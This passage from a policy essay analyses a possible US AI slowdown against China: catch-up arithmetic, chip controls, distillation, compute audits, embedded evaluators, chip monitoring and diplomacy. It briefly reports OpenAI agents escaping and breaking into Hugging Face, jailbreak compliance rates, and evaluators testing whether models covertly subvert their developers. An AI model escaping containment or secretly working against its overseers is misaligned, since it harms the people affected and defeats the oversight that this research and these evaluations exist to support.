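If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after about 12 months, compared with 7 months for a follower that doesn't need to copy. The leader loses most of its lead early, while there is still much to copy. After six months, only 2.5 of the 7 months remain, so a leader that wanted to keep a three-month lead would have to restart after about five months.

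The trouble is that a measured lead of seven months fits many combinations of e and k:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Lead once the leader has settled at half speed | Time to draw level after a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None; the follower passes after 18 months | 8 months |
| 70% | 2 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 3 months | 18 months |

If Chinese labs do most of their own research, as the Zyphra post argues, they are close to the first row, and a leader that slows for long will lose its lead. If distillation is the core of their development, as the American agencies believe, they are nearer the last row, and the United States can slow down while losing much less of its lead. In politics, people who stress how much China copies tend to oppose slowing down, although on this model their claim makes a slowdown safer.

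Distillation is only part of k. Followers also learn from published papers, open-weight models and engineers who change jobs, so k could be large even if the sceptics are right about distillation. During a slowdown, k may fall if a leader releases fewer models, or rise if it publishes more of its research.

The equation doesn't cover theft, which removes the lead in one step. If the theft happens while the leader is at full speed, the leader regains half of its seven-month lead in about seven months. If the leader has stopped, the follower catches up at once and then passes it. If the chance of a successful theft is 5% a month, a leader that plans to stop for 12 months has only a 54% chance (0.95^12) of avoiding one during that time.

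### Slowing the followers

Governments and companies can try to lower both e and k. In the illustration, starting from the same seven-month lead, halving them has these effects:

| | Settled lead, leader at full speed | Settled lead, leader at half speed | Time to draw level after a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| Copying halved | 14 months | 4 months | 15 months |
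| Own research halved | 8.5 months | 3.5 months | 17 months |
| Both halved | 17 months | 7 months | 24 months |

If the follower's own research and its copying were both slowed by half, the leader could work at half speed and keep its current seven-month lead. If the leader stopped completely, slowing the follower's research would delay it more than blocking copying would, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

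Chip controls act mainly on the follower's own research. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said the best American chip designs were about four times as capable as China's best domestic chips and were made in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. Anthropic's essay in May cited an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic competes with the companies these controls restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a safety argument for them.

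Until recently, Chinese labs could get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences when data centres abroad supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced American computing power. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its compute and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that if Moonshot loses overseas access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 may slip to mid-2027. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

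These forecasts come from unnamed people and describe a complete loss of access, which has not happened. A longer interval could also mean larger steps between models. Still, the rule has already had some effect. The Business Times reported that by late November Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described developers suddenly losing tactics they had long relied on.

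The usual objection is that controls push China to build its own chips and so weaken the leader's position in the long run. Some evidence supports this. In September 2025 Huawei announced a series of AI chips with memory of its own design, after American rules had cut it off from the best foreign memory. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia are also guaranteed customers for Huawei. Anthropic replies that China's large chip programmes began years before the controls. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, in which Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. On those figures, Huawei's output would grow only if Nvidia's more than doubled. The controls therefore probably help the leader much more than they help Chinese chipmakers during a slowdown of a year or two, though the objection is harder to dismiss for a slowdown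 of a decade.

Controls may also push Chinese labs towards more efficient methods, as Z.AI's smaller model suggests. Anthropic responds that finding such methods takes experiments, which also need chips.

Blocking distillation affects k. The American agencies advise companies to look for accounts that reach maximum use immediately, share their findings with each other, and subtly change their answers when they suspect a distiller. If a company wrongly suspects a legitimate customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Blocking works less well once strong open-weight models exist, because anyone can distil from those without an account. Lambert thinks open-weight models may even be easier to learn from. By publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot gave every other follower a teacher model about three months behind the frontier.

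### What the spread means for danger

Each of these routes gives more developers and users access to dangerous abilities, and developers who catch up later often have weaker safeguards. In tests by CAISI, a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. Anthropic also expects distilled models to lose the original models' safeguards, since distillers ask for useful answers and have little reason to ask for refusals.

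Chinese military researchers have also used distillation, training defence systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which AsiaOne reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

The risk of accidents depends mostly on how many developers are at the dangerous level. If each one has a 1% chance per month of causing a catastrophe, a single developer has an 11% chance over a year, and six of them together have a 52% chance. The risk of misuse depends more on how many people can use the model without restrictions, and one open-weight release can extend that access from a few companies' staff to anyone who can pay for the chips.

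A lead gives defenders time to prepare before followers catch up. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Followers will eventually have models just as good at finding such flaws, and some will publish the weights.

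A slowdown can shorten this head start. In the illustration, a follower seven months behind at full speed reaches the leader's present level in seven months. Once the leader has settled at half speed, the follower is two months of progress behind and also moves at half speed, so it takes four months. Defenders would have less time to fix flaws between the first private use of a model and the public release of a similar one, although new abilities would also arrive half as often. Also halving the rate of copying would lengthen the head start to eight months.

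## Verification and agreements between the United States and China

If its followers also slow down, a leader doesn't have to rely on blocking their access to chips or stopping them from copying its work. But it has to know whether they are slowing down as promised, and to detect any cheating before the cheater has gained much.

If two labs accept the 15% research cap and one secretly goes back to 64%, Gan's square-root rule implies that the cheating lab gains about 1.5 months of full-speed progress on the other in three months. If both had promised to stop completely, cheating would gain it three months of progress. A country with a lead of four to eight months could discover the cheating that late and still be ahead, as long as AI was not making each month of research worth far more than the last. A country that was already behind would fall further back.

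### Auditing how companies use compute

Larsen and Dean's cap depends on companies reporting what their chips do. In the scheme that Larsen and Dean propose, a company would take three steps:

1. It logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, with which model and data, and whether the output feeds into training.
2. It sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else, using AI and human reviewers, and converts hours on different chips into one unit.
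3. It publishes the shares, and an independent auditor checks them.

An auditor with these logs could catch a company that claimed to hold back while it ran large experiments. False labels are harder to catch because, as Larsen and Dean admit, capability research has no crisp definition. They think it matters little exactly where the line falls, as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute that isn't counted as capability research.

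A company could gain an advantage from even a modest false entry in its compute log. For example, a hypothetical company that leaves 7% of its compute idle could secretly use those chips for research. Under a 15% cap, this would raise its research compute by almost half and its research speed by about a fifth (√(22 ÷ 15) = 1.21). An auditor could check for this by comparing the log with the electricity bill, since busy chips draw more power than idle ones. But a log covers only the chips a company admits to using, so a company could also rent chips through a partner and leave them out.

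The nearest thing to a published example is Anthropic's own one-week estimate of its safety compute, which no outside auditor checked.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work covertly against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that a model can do harm inside a company long before release, and that the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring, which a test of the finished model doesn't cover.

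Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can see unreleased models, which would shorten the detection lag that makes secret racing pay in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Two American companies have begun to try this:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six people from METR; also SecureBio and Accenture | Four organisations, including METR, Goodfire and a team of six from Apollo |
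| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment, office space and internal tools | Limited by agreed rules; four months for Apollo |
| What they may publish | METR publishes its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings | Apollo may describe the conditions and limits of its work |

The Anthropic column is based on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Details of Apollo's work come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

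Apollo's pilot runs until about March 2027, so its results aren't available yet. For now, the best evidence of what such access can achieve is METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in and its review of Anthropic's August risk report. But both companies invited the scrutiny, so neither case tested whether evaluators would notice something a company wanted to hide.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or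 companies ignore their findings.

These pilots also don't measure how fast a company is developing AI, which is what a rival would want to know. Apollo will study whether training encourages OpenAI's models to subvert their developers, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. An evaluator could report on speed as well, but Anthropic considers information about compute and training commercially sensitive, so competitors might have to accept the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the data.

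That could work between American companies that trust the same evaluator, but it is much less likely to work between countries. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on an American non-profit's report about Anthropic, and Washington would probably trust a Chinese evaluator at Moonshot even less.

### Counting and watching chips

Governments could instead monitor the hardware. The most detailed plan is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably wipe out humanity.

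The plan would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones as they left the factory and check how they were being used.

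Some arithmetic shows which violations would be easy to spot. The table assumes that a violator wants to finish a training run in 90 days, that an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, and that each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power.

| Size of run | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | $100,000 | 4.5 kilowatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | $10 million | 0.45 megawatts |
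| 10^26 | 32,000 | $1 billion | 45 megawatts |

A secret run of 10^26 operations would use as much electricity as about 35,000 American homes, so an intelligence agency would have a good chance of noticing it. A run of 10^24 operations would need half a megawatt, which a small commercial building could supply. Governments could not find the smaller run by looking for unusual power use, so they would have to account for the chips.

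New chips are easier to account for than existing ones because only a few companies make them. Existing chips are particularly hard to account for in China, where a lab that declared smuggled Nvidia chips would be admitting that it had evaded American export controls. American officials also can't use Nvidia's sales records to track the chips China makes itself.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training new models from running existing ones. They want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips for this, but the coalition would still have to develop them, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access.

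This distinction has become less useful as AI does more research. A data centre where thousands of copies of a model answer customers' questions looks much like one where the same copies design better training methods. To tell them apart, inspectors would need something like Larsen and Dean's logs, including records of what the models were working on.

Better algorithms would also weaken the compute limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10^24 operations would, in a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research on algorithms, as countries already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. This ban would be the hardest rule to verify, because a small team can work on an algorithm without a large data centre.

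### Intelligence gathering

Intelligence agencies can monitor a rival even if it has not joined an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose that they combine chip sales records, power consumption data, public information and whistleblower reports. A suspicious finding could lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a site that a country has not declared. The United States and China would each keep its own intelligence effort, so neither would have to trust an international agency's conclusions.

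Satellites can spot a large data centre during construction, often long before anyone trains a model there. They can't show that an existing centre has switched from serving customers to training, a change that might take only days. Outside monitoring is therefore better at revealing whether a rival could train a model than whether it is training one.

Agencies also make mistakes, such as the impossible dates in the American advisory on distillation. In an agreement enforced by the threat of renewed racing, an error like that could end the slowdown. Spying to check compliance can turn into ordinary espionage, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information.

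Leicht and Singer say the science of verification is at an early stage and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible or most useful. That seems right for an agreement between countries. Within the United States, logs, auditors and embedded evaluators together would probably expose a large violation within weeks or months if a law required them. Between the United States and China, those methods would need a new agreement. Intelligence gathering would not, but it is the worst of these methods at distinguishing research from ordinary use.

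### A ban on building superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose a ban that covers every country. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without global enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition and govern it through an executive council, with only the two of them as members at first. Keeping the council small would let them change the limits quickly. Other countries could gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses by joining, and might face economic sanctions if they refused. Scher and colleagues believe the coalition could suppress dangerous development in countries that stayed outside.

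The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues set out stages that build up to the full agreement and acknowledge several costs:

- The world would forgo some useful AI.
- Governments could abuse some of the new powers.
- Verification could expose secrets.
- Industry and financial markets would lose money.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.

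Beijing may not think the United States would lose its lead under the agreement. People could keep using existing models, the best of which are American. New training runs would have to stay below 10^24 operations, less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025. The agreement could therefore preserve the present gap for years, which might make it harder for China to accept.

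Scher and colleagues say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They believe it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but could become less effective as AI advances. The agreement is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and Anthropic's November disclosure about its threshold suggests that little time may be left. A version written today might need to restrict the use of existing models for research as well as the training of new ones.

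### Pausing before an agreement

In the AI Futures Project's plan, described earlier, American developers pause before there is a treaty, and the two governments then negotiate. The fallback is to go as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland names the MIRI agreement and an international slowdown designed by the AI Futures Project as possible deals.

The pause would leave negotiators very little time. In the earlier illustration of copying, a leader that wanted to keep three months of its lead had to restart development after about five months. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles took six years to negotiate, with a long interruption. Washington and Beijing took until November to hold the next round of an AI dialogue they had agreed on in September.

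The plan would work better if China accepted a temporary mutual pause early in the talks, because the United States' lead would then stop shrinking while negotiators worked on the details. Even a crude limit on new large training runs would help, since large runs are the easiest violations to detect. If China refused, the United States would have used up some of its lead before starting the fallback.

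### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists think that rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state that expected to fall permanently behind would disable the leader's AI project before it finished, for instance by hacking its data centres, and that a leader that knew this would hold back. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction. It reverses the follower problem, because a follower could force the leader to slow down without having caught up.

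An attacker would have to destroy much of a lab's research compute to slow its research substantially. If research speed follows the square root of compute, destroying half would slow the lab by only 29%, and halving its speed would require destroying three quarters. An attack on model weights or research code might slow the lab more, but only if the lab had no secure copies.

Sabotage would also make verification harder. A list of every large data centre would help inspectors, but it would also give an attacker a list of targets. A state that expected attacks would have reason to hide its chips or spread them over many small sites. Threats of sabotage would still depend on good intelligence, because the attacker would have to detect a dangerous project in time. Such threats may be most useful as a last resort against a state that has been caught breaking an agreement.

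Secret attacks could also make accidents more dangerous. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have begun to deal with that last problem. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence" where China uses "AI".

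Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump named superintelligence as an area for cooperation. They expect to meet again in December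 at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, so it can't reveal a secret project. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Still, a shared definition of a serious incident would be useful later, because the same event could then trigger a slowdown in both countries.

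American leaders oppose going further, largely because of China. The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because the country would lose its competitive edge, and said AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they build but also to stay ahead, and in November he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules at the Shenzhen summit.

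### How China sees a slowdown

Chinese critics regard the American debate as an attempt at containment. Qi (2026) quotes several of them in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that companies losing their advantage naturally want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would do so itself. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a way for American companies to protect their own interests. Both thought that the companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one shared the goal of keeping the United States ahead.

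Global Times follows the official line, so these quotations show what the Chinese government wants people to hear more than what its specialists think in private. But Lian Jye Su, an outside analyst at the research firm Omdia, reached a similar conclusion about policy. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Su said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and that Beijing treats AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

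China has made its own proposals on AI risk. It released an updated risk framework in September, and the head of its Ministry of State Security called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Xi has proposed a global framework for governing AI and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Even the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark came in a call for all sides to work together. Two weeks later, China described its dialogue with Washington as an important pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

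Beijing therefore seems willing to discuss accidents, testing and human control, but unwilling to accept a limit on the speed of AI development designed by American companies. Its support for open-source AI would be an obstacle even to a jointly designed agreement, because published weights can't be recalled. Exchanging test methods might help Chinese developers recognise dangerous behaviour in their own models, which Singer thinks could change Beijing's position.

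### Chip controls and cooperation

Amodei's September essay gave the Chinese critics some of their best evidence. He wrote that pacing the whole world would require cooperation with China, while also urging Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). China described the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

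The American government has combined the same two policies. Its new rule on Chinese access to overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips remained unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs could strain the improved relationship.

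Supporters of the controls can reply that the controls slow the follower whether or not it cooperates. In the earlier illustration, halving the follower's own research let the leader halt for 17 months instead of 12 before the follower caught up. Giving up the controls before an agreement would also leave the United States with less to offer.

But an agreement could last much longer than that. Suppose that China would never sign one while the controls remained, and that an agreement would hold for five years. Lifting the controls would then gain time on average if it raised the chance of an agreement above

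(17 − 12) ÷ (60 − 12) = 10%.

There is no evidence that it would. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the talks would collapse and China would keep the extra chips.

A conditional offer would avoid part of this risk. The United States could license chips for Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors, which would benefit China and make the chips easier to count. Scher and colleagues propose a similar offer of AI infrastructure to countries that join. But a chip offer may be worth less than it once was. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, Chinese labs might still want the chips even if their government preferred domestic ones.

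### Going first as a signal

Ma predicts that no company will really slow down, and an American pause could persuade sceptics in China only if they could see it. Most of the slowdowns in 2026, however, became public late or depended on the companies' own accounts. Larsen and Dean's audited disclosures would help, because a company could use them, without waiting for a treaty, to show that it had cut its capability research.

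First steps by one side have had mixed results in arms control. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States continued its own, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

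In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a nuclear test ban treaty after years of talks, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. In 1985 the American government wanted to keep testing and doubted that it could verify a complete ban. Today's situation is closer to 1985. China has not said that it wants a limit on the speed of AI development, and nobody can detect a training run as easily as a nuclear explosion in the air.

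Opponents of going first also expect China to use the time to catch up. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China did not slow down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, adds that American restrictions on open-weight models would help China spread its own, noting that Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months. This argument is more about market share than danger, but it would matter to a government deciding whether to take part.

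A short, visible pause would still be a low-risk way to test China's response. A leader seven months ahead that paused for two months would lose at most two months of its lead, even if the follower didn't slow at all. Washington's support would make the pause a stronger signal. Anthropic can delay its own training, but it can't promise Beijing that the American government will restrain the other companies, and Trump and Johnson have both said they don't want to restrain them.
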